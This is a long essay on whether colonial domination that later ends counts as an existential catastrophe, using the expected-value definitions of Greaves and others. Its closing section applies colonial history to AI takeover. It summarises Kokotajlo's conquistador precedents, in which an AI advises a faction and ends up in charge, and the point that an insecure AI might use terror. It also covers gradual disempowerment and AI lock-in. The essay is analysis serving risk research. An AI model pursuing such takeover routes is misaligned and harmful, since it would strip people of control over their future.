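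A wrong is a catastrophe only if it does very great harm to many people. If being ruled without a say were enough to count as such harm, nearly every government before the twentieth century would be a catastrophe, including the one in Britain, where most adults could not vote until 1918. The word would then no longer distinguish the Congo in 1900 from Accra in 1930. It is more useful to say that British rule in the Gold Coast wronged nearly everyone subject to it and gravely harmed some, above all the people it attacked in Asante or sent to the mines. On the evidence of height and income, it was not a catastrophe for the population as a whole.

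That does not make colonial rule benign, because burning a city and forcing men to work in mines were strong reasons to prevent it. Ending the slave raids was a strong reason in its favour and might have justified intervention in the north in the 1890s, but it can hardly justify denying people control of their government for another half-century.

The Gold Coast shows that foreign rule did not have to bring mass death, so the catastrophes in the other four territories cannot be blamed on foreign rule alone. The rulers' aims also mattered. The British earned revenue and trade from cocoa that Africans grew on their own land, so they had reason to leave the farmers alone. In Namibia, settlers wanted the land itself. Moradi and colleagues would expect living standards to improve least in colonies where settlers wanted land, though they note that heights rose in Kenya, where settlers also took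 much of it.

This report includes the Gold Coast as the most favourable of its five cases, so it cannot show how often subjugation turns out this well. The rise in living standards there also does not reduce the number of people who died in the Congo or Bengal. Cocoa farmers had little more power over their governor than Congolese villagers had over theirs, but they were fortunate that his interests largely matched their own. In the Northern Territories, where people had no cocoa to sell, the same government wanted their labour and made their chiefs supply it.

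## When a domination that ends counts as an existential catastrophe

The best-known definitions of an existential catastrophe require a permanent loss, but some philosophers have concluded that a domination can be one even if people later escape from it. They were considering imagined world dictatorships that might or might not fall. Foreign rule in the Congo, India, Namibia, the Gold Coast and most of Ireland raises the same difficulty, even if the question is only whether it was an existential catastrophe for a single people. It ended, so it seems not to meet the best-known definitions, but nobody living under foreign rule in 1900 knew that it would end.

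### Permanence in Bostrom's and Ord's definitions

In 2002 Bostrom defined an existential risk as one that could wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom 2013) changed the wording to the premature extinction of such life or "the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". Bostrom also sorted disasters by how many generations they affect. A "trans-generational" disaster affects many generations, while a "pan-generational" one affects all or almost all future generations. Only a pan-generational disaster can be existential, so a worldwide tyranny that lasted three hundred years and then fell would not qualify, however cruel it was.

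In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe more briefly as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". The definition doesn't include the word "permanent", but the Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves notes in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023) that Ord's discussion makes clear he requires permanence too.

Torres (2015), in *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, objects that "permanent" is too strong. Under that definition, a disaster that crippled civilisation for a billion years would not count as an existential catastrophe if people then recovered. Torres also argues that the scale Bostrom used in a 2008 book, from "personal" through "local" and "global" to "transgenerational", confuses how far a disaster spreads with how long its effects last. The bombing of Hiroshima hit one city but affected several generations. Colonial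 conquest is similar. The German war against the Herero was local, but their descendants are still dealing with its effects.

A domination can also end without anyone getting free. Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, imagine a regime that controls the whole world through mass surveillance and leaves no chance of escape. It lasts for thousands of years, until a supervolcano ruins agriculture and everyone dies. They date the existential catastrophe to the takeover rather than the eruption, because once the regime was in control, something was bound to wipe out humanity eventually.

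Cotton-Barratt and Ord's harder case is a regime from which humanity has a slight chance of escaping. If a definition that requires permanence excludes the takeover, it leaves out the sort of event that people who study these risks want to prevent. If it includes the takeover and people later escape, the loss was not permanent. They conclude that potential is a matter of degree, and they define an existential catastrophe as an event that causes "the loss of a large fraction of expected value".

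### Actual loss and expected loss

Expected value is the average value of the possible futures, weighted by probability. Greaves's paper is largely about whether to define existential catastrophe by the value humanity actually loses or by the expected value it loses.

If actual loss is what matters, nobody can be certain at the time whether an existential catastrophe has happened. For example, if a dictatorship takes over the world and has a 1% chance of falling soon, there is a 1% chance that the takeover was not an existential catastrophe.

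Greaves considers this definition reasonable but finds one of its implications a little strange. Suppose someone helps a stranger across the road. The delay changes whom the stranger meets and which children are born, and a century later a descendant of one of those children sets up a permanent world dictatorship. Helping the stranger actually led to the loss of most of humanity's future, so this definition counts it as an existential catastrophe. Greaves considers this harmless, since nobody could have foreseen the result and refusing to help might equally have led to disaster.

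One way to avoid the result is to count only the harm within the event itself. Greaves thinks this fairly plausible for ordinary catastrophes such as the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami, whose deaths were part of the event. But it would exclude the standard examples of existential catastrophe, because most of the value lost in a permanent dictatorship is lost by people not yet born when it takes over.

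She herself prefers to define an existential catastrophe as an event that causes a permanent loss of a large fraction of humanity's expected value. "Humanity" here includes any intelligent, sentient successors, and the expected value is based on the probabilities that the available evidence supports.

### Why "potential" reduces to expected value

Bostrom and Ord write about potential instead. Greaves argues that this comes to the same thing once someone says what potential is.

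If humanity's potential means the best future that is still possible, hardly anything can reduce it, because hardly anything ever becomes strictly impossible. Even after extinction, a freak quantum fluctuation could in principle put every human being back together atom by atom. Greaves gives a more serious example, a world dictatorship with a "narrow escape hatch". Its structure and technology will very probably keep it in power until humans die out, but there is about a 1% chance that people will overthrow it. The best possible future is as good as it was before the takeover, so on this definition humanity has lost no potential. Greaves thinks the takeover should plainly count as an existential catastrophe.

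Someone who calls colonial rule harmless because its subjects could still recover makes a similar mistake. A good future remained possible for the Congolese in 1900, but it had become much less likely.

Potential could instead mean how well things would go if humanity acted as wisely as it could. Greaves rejects this definition too. People fear a permanent dictatorship because they do not expect humanity to act wisely under one, so a measure that assumes wise conduct would leave out the danger. The remaining option is to weight the value of each possible future by its probability, which gives expected value.

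### Three chances of overthrow

Greaves's test compares the expected value of humanity's future with and without the event:

E(without the event) − E(with the event) > α × [E(without the event) − E(extinction)]

The term α is the fraction of value that an event must destroy to count as an existential catastrophe. She measures the loss against immediate, painless extinction to leave out any value that does not depend on humanity, such as the happiness of undiscovered aliens.

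In an invented example, a free future is worth 100, a permanent dictatorship 2 and extinction 0. Before a regime takes over, the free future is certain, so the expected value is 100. If p is the chance that the regime is later overthrown, and its overthrow would restore the full value of 100, the expected value after the takeover is 100p + 2(1 − p).

| Chance of overthrow | Expected value | Loss | Counts if α is 90% | Counts if α is 50% |
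|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.0 | 97% | Yes | Yes |
| 30% | 31.4 | 69% | No | Yes |
| 60% | 60.8 | 39% | No | No |

Greaves suggests that thresholds of 90% and 50% would both be reasonable. The takeover stops counting as an existential catastrophe once the chance of overthrow reaches about 8% under the 90% threshold, or about 49% under the 50% threshold. For any chance between 8% and 49%, the answer therefore depends on an arbitrary choice of threshold.

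In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) find no agreement on how much value an event must destroy, or how probable it must be that the loss is permanent, for the event to count as an existential catastrophe. They think this vagueness makes the definitions unfit for rigorous risk assessment. Greaves holds that the concept itself is vague, so an exact threshold would misrepresent it. That is a fair defence of the concept, but it does not help two analysts settle a disagreement about a particular case.

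The result also depends on what would have happened without the takeover. Suppose there was a 30% chance of a nuclear war that would kill everyone, and the dictatorship removes that danger for good. The risk of war had already lowered the expected value of the future from 100 to 70. If people have a 60% chance of overthrowing the regime, the takeover reduces expected value by 13% instead of 39%. Bostrom accepts that even an existential catastrophe could be beneficial if it prevented a worse one. Defenders of British rule on the Gold Coast reason similarly when they cite the slave raids it stopped, and their argument depends on how accurately they estimate what would have happened without British rule.

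### An unlikely escape

Suppose the dictatorship has a 1% chance of being overthrown, and it is overthrown. Judged by actual loss, it was not an existential catastrophe. Greaves suggests instead describing the history as an existential catastrophe followed by equally large good fortune. The takeover reduced expected value from 100 to 3, and the overthrow raised it back to 100.

Cotton-Barratt and Ord call such good fortune an "existential eucatastrophe". J. R. R. Tolkien coined "eucatastrophe" for the sudden happy turn at the end of a fairy tale. Cotton-Barratt and Ord's examples include the origin of life, after which the planet's prospects may have become far better.

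For Greaves, the advantage of this description is that it recognizes both that people had reason, on the evidence available at the time, to do almost anything to prevent the takeover, and that its effects later proved much less bad than they had expected. An account based only on actual loss would omit the first fact.

The same method can count further losses if hope of independence later disappears. In the 30% case, expected value falls from 100 to 31.4 at the takeover. If the regime then crushes the last resistance, expected value falls to 2, a loss of 94% of what remained. Under the 50% threshold, both losses are existential catastrophes. In the 60% case, only the defeat of the resistance counts. A regime that looked likely to fall can therefore cause an existential catastrophe decades after it takes power.

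Cotton-Barratt and Ord say that a later escape "balanced out" the earlier loss. This is true of expected value in their example, where the escape restores all 97 points that were lost, but the people who died under the regime did not benefit from it.

### A lock-in that only the rulers know about

Humanity may also be wrong about its chances. In a case Greaves calls "Secret lock-in", a dictatorship takes over the world and life becomes grim for most people. A resistance movement forms, and its members reasonably hope to win within their lifetimes. In fact, AI technology has made the regime permanent, but only the dictators' inner circle knows this.

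Greaves thinks the existential catastrophe happened at the takeover. If people discovered the truth fifty years later, the discovery would not be another catastrophe. To get this answer, she has to be careful about how an event changes expected value.

Suppose the resistance reasonably puts its chance of success at 60%, which makes the expected value of the future 60.8. Then a defector brings proof that the regime is permanent. The simplest method, called conditioning, evaluates the future given that people have this proof. The expected value falls to about 2, so the discovery seems to destroy 97% of the remaining value, which makes it an existential catastrophe in its own right.

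Greaves prefers counterfactual imaging, which means working out what would happen if people made the discovery while holding fixed everything the discovery does not cause. A defector's documents do not make a regime permanent, so the chance that it is permanent and the expected value both stay the same. The distinction comes from decision theory, where philosophers use it for Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about a choice that is good evidence of a reward but does not cause it.

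The loss still depends a good deal on how the event is described. The same events could be described as "a dictatorship takes over" or as "a dictatorship that nobody can ever remove takes over". The loss is 39% under the first description, if the evidence suggests a 60% chance of overthrow, and 98% under the second.

Another approach uses objective chances instead of evidence. On this view, the regime's chance of falling was close to zero from the start, whatever anyone believed. These would be everyday chances, like a coin's half chance of landing heads, or the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis, which President Kennedy put at "somewhere between one out of three and even". Cotton-Barratt and Ord mean objective probabilities. Greaves leans towards evidence, because an event can have different chances in physics, psychology and political science, and someone would have to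 say which one counts.

### Vast suffering that is brief

In Greaves's other case, the domination does not last. A powerful sadist creates an astronomical number of people in the twenty-first century who live in constant torment. They outnumber everyone expected to live from 2200 onwards. They have no descendants, the sadist dies, and after 2200 life returns to normal. If the rest of the future is worth 100 and this suffering is worth −100, the total is 0, the same as extinction. On a definition based only on expected value, the episode is an existential catastrophe, even though it ends within two centuries.

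Greaves includes the word "permanent" in her own definition partly to exclude such cases, for a practical reason. They are unrealistic, and the dangers that actually worry people would reduce welfare across the whole of the future, so a narrower definition keeps attention on those dangers. The victims' suffering is just as bad whether or not the definition covers it.

The condition excludes the sadist case only if "permanent" means that humanity's prospects, measured again from each later date, are still much worse than they would have been. The case then fails the condition, because prospects are no longer much worse after 2200. Measured from the 2020s, however, the loss is permanent, because it will always be true that the sadist's victims suffered.

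But that reading is open to Torres's objection again. Suppose humanity has a billion years ahead of it, and everyone knows that a dictatorship will last for the first 600 million and then collapse. On the figures used above, the dictatorship destroys about 59% of the value of the future. Once it has collapsed, people's prospects are as good as they would have been without it, so the loss is not permanent. Yet it would be odd to deny that this was an existential catastrophe. Whether a domination counts as one seems to depend on how much of the future it takes up, and its ending matters mainly because it limits that share.

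### One people, judged in 1900 and after independence

The test is about humanity, but it can also apply to a single people. Bostrom (2002) calls such cases "local terminal" risks and gives permanent enslavement as an example.

In Greaves's case people wrongly think they can escape. Colonial subjects could make the opposite mistake, and in 1900 it was not foolish to think that foreign rule would probably last for good. That year Free State forces attacked the Kuba capital for the second time in two years. Most of the Americas had broken away from Europe by then, but outside Haiti the new rulers were mainly descendants of settlers, so this was weak evidence that a conquered African people would ever govern itself again. Even in 1955, a proposal to free the Congo within thirty years caused an outcry in Belgium.

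Suppose an imaginary people's future is worth 100 under its own government, 20 under permanent foreign rule and 0 if the people is destroyed. Permanent foreign rule scores higher than the world dictatorship did because colonial subjects still married, farmed and held festivals. Suppose also that the evidence available in 1900 supports a 10% chance that this people will regain its freedom with its prospects intact.

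| When and how someone judges | Value | Loss | Counts if α is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| In 1900, by expected value | 28 | 72% | Yes |
| After independence, if prospects are fully restored | 99 | 1% | No |
| After independence, if recovery is partial | 60 | 40% | No |
| After independence, if the people remains a dispossessed minority | 30 | 70% | Yes |

The single point lost in the second row represents the decades under foreign rule. The verdict changes between dates because people learned more in the meantime. It also differs between peoples who became independent on the same day, because any of the last three outcomes could follow independence. These rows are estimates too. The Congo's future was still open in 1960, and someone who judged it that July would have missed nearly everything that later went wrong.

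Later evidence can improve an estimate of how much a conquered people lost in the long run, so the later verdict should replace the earlier one on that question, as a defender of the argument for benign subjugation might argue. But it should not replace the earlier verdict on how much reason anyone had to prevent the conquest. If a man points a revolver with five of its six chambers loaded at a stranger, pulls the trigger and hits the empty chamber, the stranger's survival is no evidence that the act was harmless or that a bystander should have let him do it. The comparison understates the harm of colonial rule, because the stranger survived, whereas many of the conquered died.

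The test also has a technical problem with old events. By 1970 everyone knew that the conquest had taken place, so its probability was already 100%. Supposing that it happened would therefore change nothing, and the test would give a loss of zero. Greaves calls this the "problem of old catastrophes". Philosophers of science face the same puzzle when a new theory explains a long-known fact, because a fact already accepted cannot make the theory more probable. Greaves's most direct answer is that an event's status is relative to a time. Someone who asks in 1970 whether the conquest *was* an existential catastrophe should use the evidence that people had just before it.

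Evidence varies between people as well as over time. Leopold's officials knew how much money the rubber brought in and how much trouble his critics were causing him in London, while a villager in the forest knew neither. On Greaves's approach, the officials and the villager could reach different verdicts on the same regime, and both could be right given what they knew.

### Why a few generations barely change the total

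The second row of the table shows a loss of only 1%. The method gives roughly this result whenever a domination ends without lasting damage, and the loss appears smaller when the future is longer.

Bostrom's most cautious estimate assumes that Earth could support a billion people at a time for another billion years, or about 10^16 lives in total. The highest well-known estimate of the Congo's loss under Leopold, 10 million people, is one billionth of that. Even Sullivan and Hickel's figure of 165 million excess deaths in India, which is measured against a very low baseline death rate, is less than two in every hundred million. No atrocity in history could come near a 50% threshold through its deaths alone.

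The same thing happens with one people over a much shorter period. On a common estimate, the German war and the camps reduced the Herero population by about 63,000, or nearly four in five. If their numbers in Namibia stay at today's 179,000 for the next ten thousand years and each person lives to 60, about 30 million Herero will live in that time. The loss of 63,000 is equal to 0.2% of that total, so the near-destruction of the nation barely affects the sum.

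If the genocide left every later generation half as large as it would otherwise have been, the loss would be 50%, because half of the people who could have lived never will. Whether to count those missing people is disputed. They count in full on the total view in population ethics, which defines the value of a history as the sum of the welfare of everyone who ever lives. Greaves notes that the implications are much less clear on views based only on effects on particular people, who would have to exist for anything to be good or bad for them.

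These sums are correct, but they only measure proportions, and 63,000 people do not suffer less because 30 million others come after them.

### "Mere ripples" and the critics

Bostrom was thinking on the same scale in 2002 when he called the worst disasters of the past "mere ripples". He thought that these disasters, including both world wars, smallpox and droughts, had made little difference to how much people suffer or flourish overall and had not decided humanity's long-term future. He didn't list colonial conquest or slavery, but the same reasoning would cover them. In 2013 he observed that the world wars, the Spanish flu and the Holocaust "scarcely register" on a graph of world population over the previous century.

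In 2013 he wanted to show how little can be learned about an existential catastrophe from its death toll. He quotes Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity and one that kills everyone. Most people think the largest difference is between peace and the first war. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater, because only the second would destroy all of the future. He was not suggesting that the death of 99% of humanity would be minor.

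*Endgame Philosophy* complains that the graph turns humanity into a data point that "has survived and moved on". It also argues that genocide meets Bostrom's own definition, because people who commit genocide want to remove some ways of being human for good, which looks like a permanent limit on human potential. The point has some force, since a language or religion does not come back after its last speakers or followers die. But Bostrom requires a drastic loss to humanity's potential as a whole, and even the complete removal of one way of life leaves most of that potential in place.

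Cremer and Kemp object that all these definitions are "fixated on future value", so they treat the loss of a possible future as the tragedy, rather than the suffering of people who exist. They also call the line between existential and other global catastrophes arbitrary, and consider whether a single catastrophe can change humanity's course to be one of the great unanswered questions of history. If that question is still open, Bostrom had no good grounds for his confidence that past disasters did not determine humanity's long-term fate. European conquest helped to decide which languages, states and economic systems now dominate the world, and nobody knows how that will affect people in a thousand years.

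The usual reply to such critics is that a disaster can be terrible without being existential. This is a correct reading of Bostrom. He called some endurable disasters extremely horrible, and he wrote in 2013 that there are clearly moral ends other than preventing existential catastrophe.

The reply is less successful against a complaint about priorities. Bostrom calculates that cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least 100 million lives. That is about six times as many as died in India's three great drought famines, even on Maharatna's highest estimates. He also warns against frittering away scarce altruism on "feel-good projects of suboptimal efficacy". Cremer and Kemp suspect that work on catastrophes that do not threaten the whole future would count as such a project. A disaster could then get no money even if everyone agreed it was terrible. They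 acknowledge that Ord is more moderate and would spend something on large catastrophes, because these could make an existential one more likely. But on that reasoning, a famine matters mainly for what it might lead to, rather than for the people who starve in it.

This ranking may help a donor decide what to fund next, but it cannot make a past atrocity less bad. Lord Lytton could have spent more on famine relief in the Deccan in 1877, as officials in Bihar had done three years earlier, without making human extinction any more likely.

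Cremer and Kemp propose studying catastrophes separately from the ethics of extinction and of different kinds of society. A researcher could then call a famine a catastrophe, and record how many people it killed and why, without first deciding how many people will live in the next billion years or what their lives will be worth.

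## Colonial outcomes as evidence about AI

On Greaves's approach, whether a takeover counts as an existential catastrophe depends largely on the chance that people will later escape from it. No advanced AI has ruled people, so researchers have no past cases from which to estimate that chance, and colonial history is a tempting substitute. Writers on AI risk have used colonial history for years, but mostly to argue about how a takeover might begin rather than how it might end.

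### The conquistadors as precedents for takeover

In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (2020), the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo draws on three early sixteenth-century conquests. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men and 13 horses. Two years later he took the Aztec capital with about 1,000 Spaniards and at least 80,000 local allies. Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers and captured its emperor. By 1513 Afonso de Albuquerque had seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal, usually with about a thousand European troops.

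Kokotajlo infers that a small force can sometimes conquer a large region quickly with only a modest lead in technology and in what he calls strategic and diplomatic cunning, even when the invaders know little about the region and fight each other. Cortés, for example, had to defeat a Spanish force that had come to arrest him. An AI might therefore not need god-like weapons to take over the world. It might advise one human faction in a conflict and end up in charge of that faction.

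Critics replied that smallpox, rather than cunning, brought down the American empires. Kokotajlo at first added a caveat that such conquests happen in times of chaos, then withdrew it after reading three long histories. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he said his overall opinion had not changed. His best evidence against the disease theory is that plague did not help Afonso. But Afonso wanted ports, not whole empires, so the only case without an epidemic did not involve conquering a large population.

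Kokotajlo warns that he is not a historian and that a single set of case studies proves nothing about AI. His cases are good evidence for his claim that a small force can win, but they do not show whether the losers recover, because his accounts stop once the conquerors are in control. Mexico and Peru both became independent about three centuries later, which would count as recovery if sovereignty were the only measure.

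Conquerors may treat the people they conquer worse when their advantage is narrow, because they feel less secure. *Cortés, AI Risk, and the Dynamics of Competing Conquerors* points out that Cortés relied heavily on terror to make groups submit. An AI that was unsure of its dominance might use torture for the same reason, while one that could easily overpower humans would not need to.

### Australia, New Zealand and the weaker side's bargaining power

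*Some random thoughts about historical colonization conflicts* draws nearly the opposite lesson from Britain's treatment of the Māori and of Aboriginal Australians. Both peoples suffered terrible violence and lost most of their land, but according to the essay, the Māori did noticeably better. Their guns and strong fortifications made them expensive to fight, their farming and trade made them worth dealing with, and they had chiefs with whom the British could negotiate. In 1840 many of those chiefs signed the Treaty of Waitangi, which recognised some Māori land rights, though the English text gave away far more sovereignty than the Māori one. In Australia the British treated the land as belonging to nobody.

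Timing may also have mattered, because Britain settled New Zealand about fifty years after Australia, by which time slavery had ended in the empire and the fate of Aboriginal Australians had become an embarrassment. The essay advises a people facing a stronger power to close the technological gap quickly, show that it can inflict losses, and make itself useful as a trading partner. It also warns against provoking reprisals, as Aboriginal resistance did in Tasmania.

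The author relied on a novel, some light reading and conversations with AI systems, and wants historians to correct the account. The explanation is plausible, but the two countries differed in weapons, political organisation and date, so comparing them cannot establish which difference mattered most. The explanation also fits the point about terror, because when the gap is narrow, the weaker side has more to bargain with and the stronger side has more reason to frighten it.

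Other writers use Australia to argue that humans under AI might become politically irrelevant without anyone hating them. The settlers wanted land, and their plans did not take Aboriginal institutions into account. The comparison describes a real danger, but writers often present it in lists of historical disasters, which leave out encounters in which the stronger side did little harm. Such lists can show that a kind of disaster is possible, but not how common it is.

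In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, the Oxford economist Jean-Paul Carvalho (2025) worries more about the people who control AI than about AI escaping human control. He explores an unlikely but extreme outcome in which human-level AI concentrates the world economy in a few companies and elites no longer need other people as workers or soldiers. Most of humanity could become destitute, and the elites might see no reason for those people to exist. Carvalho writes that the closest precedent would be "the cultural devastation of indigenous societies by colonialism".

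He chooses this precedent partly because he expects AI to damage people's abilities as well as their incomes. People who cannot compete with AI may stop investing in skills, and their children would then have fewer successful adults to learn from. His milder example is the samurai, who lost their place in Japanese society once conscripted peasants had modern rifles. The colonial comparison is better evidence of how bad such an outcome could be than of how it would happen. The Herero lost their cattle and land because soldiers and officials took them, not because German ranchers outcompeted them.

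### From independence to optimism about AI

Someone could also use colonial history to argue for optimism. On this argument, humans who lost control to AI would be in the position of a colonised people. They would probably survive and one day regain control, so losing it would not be a catastrophe.

The argument's last step is no better for AI than for the Congo, and the argument also has a new premise, that AI rule belongs in the same reference class as colonial rule. A reference class is a set of past cases similar enough to a new one to inform a forecast about it. The base rate is the share of those cases with a given outcome.

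The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) makes a more modest claim without using colonial history. It lists the marginalisation and extinction of humanity among the consequences researchers fear from a loss of control, but adds that the consequences would not necessarily be catastrophic. Its example is computer viruses, which have long spread almost irreversibly without bringing down the internet. This shows that people can live with software they can't get rid of, but it is weak evidence about living under AI rule, because viruses don't govern people and the engineers who fight them still run the network.

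### Freitas-Groff's reference classes

In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023), the economist Zach Freitas-Groff looked for base rates for superhuman artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that surpasses people across most kinds of mental work. He estimated the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2070 and the share of humanity's resources that it comes to control by then. The table gives his weighted arithmetic averages for each class.

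| Reference class | What he measured | Average |
|---|---|---|
| A much more intelligent species arrives | Other species that it drives extinct | 6.7% |
| | Resources that it takes over | 6.0% |
| Known threats to humanity, such as asteroids | Chance of extinction | 0.005% |
| Earlier inventions that seemed threatening | Chance of extinction | 3.9% |
| Earlier major inventions | Chance of transforming society | 13.7% |
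| Governments and corporations | Share of resources they control | 20% |
| AI systems so far | Chance of killing everyone | 0.07% |
| | Forecast share of the economy | 30.5% |
| Consumer products | Share with a serious defect | 2.3% |

The mean estimate is about 0.03% to 4% for extinction and about 16% to 26% for AI control of resources, depending on how he combines the classes. He places existential risk somewhere between the two ranges, because extinction leaves out permanent disempowerment and AI control includes cases where AI uses the resources in ways that are good for people.

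He calls the exercise rough, and some of the figures depend heavily on his assumptions. No invention has ever caused human extinction, so a simple count would give a rate of zero. He instead starts with a prior, an estimate made before looking at the evidence, and updates it. With his prior, after n threatening inventions and no extinction, the estimated risk from the next one is 0.5 / (n + 1). That is 4.5% after ten inventions and 0.6% after eighty. Another common prior gives 1 / (n + 2), or 8.3% after ten inventions, nearly twice as much.

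None of Freitas-Groff's reference classes consists of conquered peoples. A critic could call the choice "reference-class tennis", in which each side of an argument keeps picking the class that suits it. A pessimist cites the large animals that died out after humans arrived, and an optimist cites the former colonies. Freitas-Groff replies that some classes are still more plausible than others, and that it helps to know which one a forecast depends on.

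Colonial rule resembles AI rule in that both sides can talk, trade and sign agreements, which mammoths could not do with hunters. But the colonisers were no more intelligent than the people they ruled. Indians studied British law, and Māori learned to use British guns within a few decades. If AI systems kept improving faster than people could learn from them, the gap between AI and human abilities would widen, and the comparison with other species would fit better.

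### How much depends on the survivors' fate

The gap between Freitas-Groff's two estimates consists mostly of futures in which humans survive but AI controls a great deal. If E is the chance of extinction, C the chance of AI control, and q the share of survivable AI control that would still count as an existential catastrophe, then

existential risk = E + q × (C − E)

This treats his figure for control as a probability, but he mostly measured shares. A 20% share could mean a one-in-five chance that AI controls everything, or a certainty that it controls a fifth. The results below use this simplification and set E at 2% and C at 21%, near the middle of his mean ranges.

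| Share of survivable AI control that counts (q) | Existential risk |
|---|---|
| None | 2% |
| A tenth | 3.9% |
| Half | 11.5% |
| Nine-tenths | 19.1% |
| All | 21% |

Doubling the chance of extinction to 4% would raise the third figure by one percentage point, while changing q from a half to nine-tenths would raise it by more than seven. Two people could agree on everything Freitas-Groff measured and still give estimates of existential risk that differ tenfold, if only one of them thinks humans would recover from AI rule or would not mind it.

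The value of q matters much less to someone who expects extinction anyway. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Kokotajlo puts the odds of the good future he hopes for, which would require international agreements on AI and democratic decisions about the values of superintelligent systems, at roughly 25% to 30%. He expects the default path to end in takeover and extinction, because AI could pursue its goals better without humans. His forecast is one person's judgement about how AI will develop, and it is far more pessimistic than the averages Freitas-Groff got from past cases.

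### The five cases under three rules

Any estimate from colonial history of how often people recover from domination depends on which outcomes the analyst counts as benign, as the five cases show.

| People | Survived | Governs itself today | No mass death under foreign rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congolese | Yes | Yes | No |
| Indians | Yes | Yes | No |
| Herero and Nama | Yes | No | No |
| Irish | Yes | Yes | No |
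| People of the Gold Coast | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Benign under this rule | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

An analyst can therefore get 100%, 80% or 20% from the same historical facts. The middle column is also open to dispute. Ghanaians govern themselves, but the Asante, who had their own kingdom before the British came, govern themselves only as part of Ghana. The Kuba are in the same position in the Congo. An analyst who coded both peoples as strictly as the Herero might keep only Ireland, and six Irish counties remain in the United Kingdom.

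These counts show how much the answer depends on the rule, but they don't estimate a rate. This report includes only territories that became sovereign states and whose peoples survived, so the first column had to be 5 of 5. Adding five peoples destroyed by conquest would change it to 5 of 10.

A random sample of five would not settle much either. If only 55% of conquered peoples survived, all five would still survive in about one sample in twenty. A larger sample of colonies would help less than its size suggests, because the cases are not statistically independent. Many colonies became free within a few decades of each other, after the same world war and during the same shift in international opinion, so the more than 80 former colonies that have gained independence since 1945 are in some ways closer to one observation than to 80.

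The value of q can't be derived from any of the three columns either. It depends on whether people could regain their prospects after losing control to AI, and what colonial history implies about that depends on why colonial rulers left.

### What ended colonial rule

In all five cases, foreign rule ended because pressures made it expensive, embarrassing or impossible to continue. Several of those pressures might be weaker against AI.

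| Pressure | Colonial example | Why it might be weaker against AI |
|---|---|---|
| Revolt | Guerrilla war in Ireland | AI could watch everyone cheaply and fight with machines |
| Cost | Belgian voters' unwillingness to send conscripts to the Congo | Machines have no families who want them home |
| War among the powers | The Second World War, which left Britain short of money to hold India | Rival AI systems might make a deal at humans' expense |
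| Outside opinion | The campaign against Leopold; UN-supervised elections in Namibia | If AI ruled everywhere, nobody would be outside |
| Need for local labour | Soldiers, miners and farmers across colonial Africa | AI and robots could do the work |

The last row may be the most important, because several of the others depend on the need for people. A strike works only against someone who needs the strikers, and a mutiny, like the Congolese army's in 1960, works only against someone who needs soldiers.

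The strongest pessimistic case rests on this dependence. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures serve people reasonably well for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, for example by voting or choosing what to buy. These systems also need human labour and thought, so they have to keep people fed, educated and willing to cooperate. Kulveit and colleagues think the second influence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

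If AI does the work instead, both influences weaken. A government funded by taxes on AI companies has less reason to listen to its citizens than one that taxes their wages. Companies that keep humans in charge lose business to those that do not. As AI companies grow richer, they can spend more on influencing laws and public opinion, which makes it harder for voters to reverse the trend. This can happen without any AI system planning a takeover. Kulveit and colleagues think that the loss of influence could become effectively irreversible, and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it.

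Some writers on AI risk acknowledge that past societies also did appalling things, including genocide, but argue that those systems still relied on people. People therefore kept some influence, and a system that failed to meet basic human needs eventually collapsed. Colonial history supports this only in part. Leopold's regime needed Congolese workers, yet it worked many of them to death for years, and a foreign campaign did more to end it than internal collapse did. Because colonial regimes depended on local people, the colonised had a means of resistance, but they often took generations to use it successfully.

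Colonisers' dependence on local labour was also a reason for cruelty. In the Congo, ABIR took hostages to make people gather rubber that it could not gather itself. An AI with robots would not need forced labourers, so humans under it might avoid those abuses. But their position might resemble that of the Herero, whose conquerors valued the land far more than the people on it. In 1904 Trotha was willing to destroy people whom the settlers could have employed.

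Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of loss. Under relative disempowerment, people may grow richer while their share of wealth and influence shrinks towards nothing. Under absolute disempowerment, AI outbids them for land and energy until they struggle to meet basic needs. Relative disempowerment resembles colonial rule in the Gold Coast, where living standards rose under a government that Africans could not remove. But the British still depended on African farmers for cocoa, whereas an AI economy might not need human labour. Kulveit and colleagues regard even relative disempowerment as an enormous loss of human potential.

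Colonial rulers also grew old and died. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) lists ageing and death among the past sources of political instability, along with foreign intervention and social or technological changes that favour new values. The Britons who gave up the Gold Coast in 1957 had grown up in a very different society from those who burned Kumasi in 1874. An AI system could in principle be copied unchanged for centuries, so people could not count on its successors thinking differently.

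### A slow escape and the risk of dying out

A hypothetical calculation shows what follows if these pressures weaken. Suppose a people under foreign rule has, in any year, a chance r of freeing itself and a chance e of dying out. If both stay constant, the chance that it ever becomes free is about r / (r + e).

The five territories spent between 75 and about 320 years under foreign rule, so 1% a year is a convenient figure for r. This rate is probably too high for conquered peoples in general, because all five territories became independent.

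| Yearly chance of freedom | Yearly chance of dying out | Chance of ever becoming free |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1% | 91% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 50% |
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 25% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 9% |

Making escape ten times harder reduces the chance of ever becoming free from 91% to 50%, even though escape remains possible. It also raises the average wait, if the people survives, from about a hundred years to about a thousand.

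Nobody knows the right figures for AI. Still, the calculation shows that an optimist who points to the end of colonial rule also needs a reason to think that people could escape AI rule before something else destroyed them.

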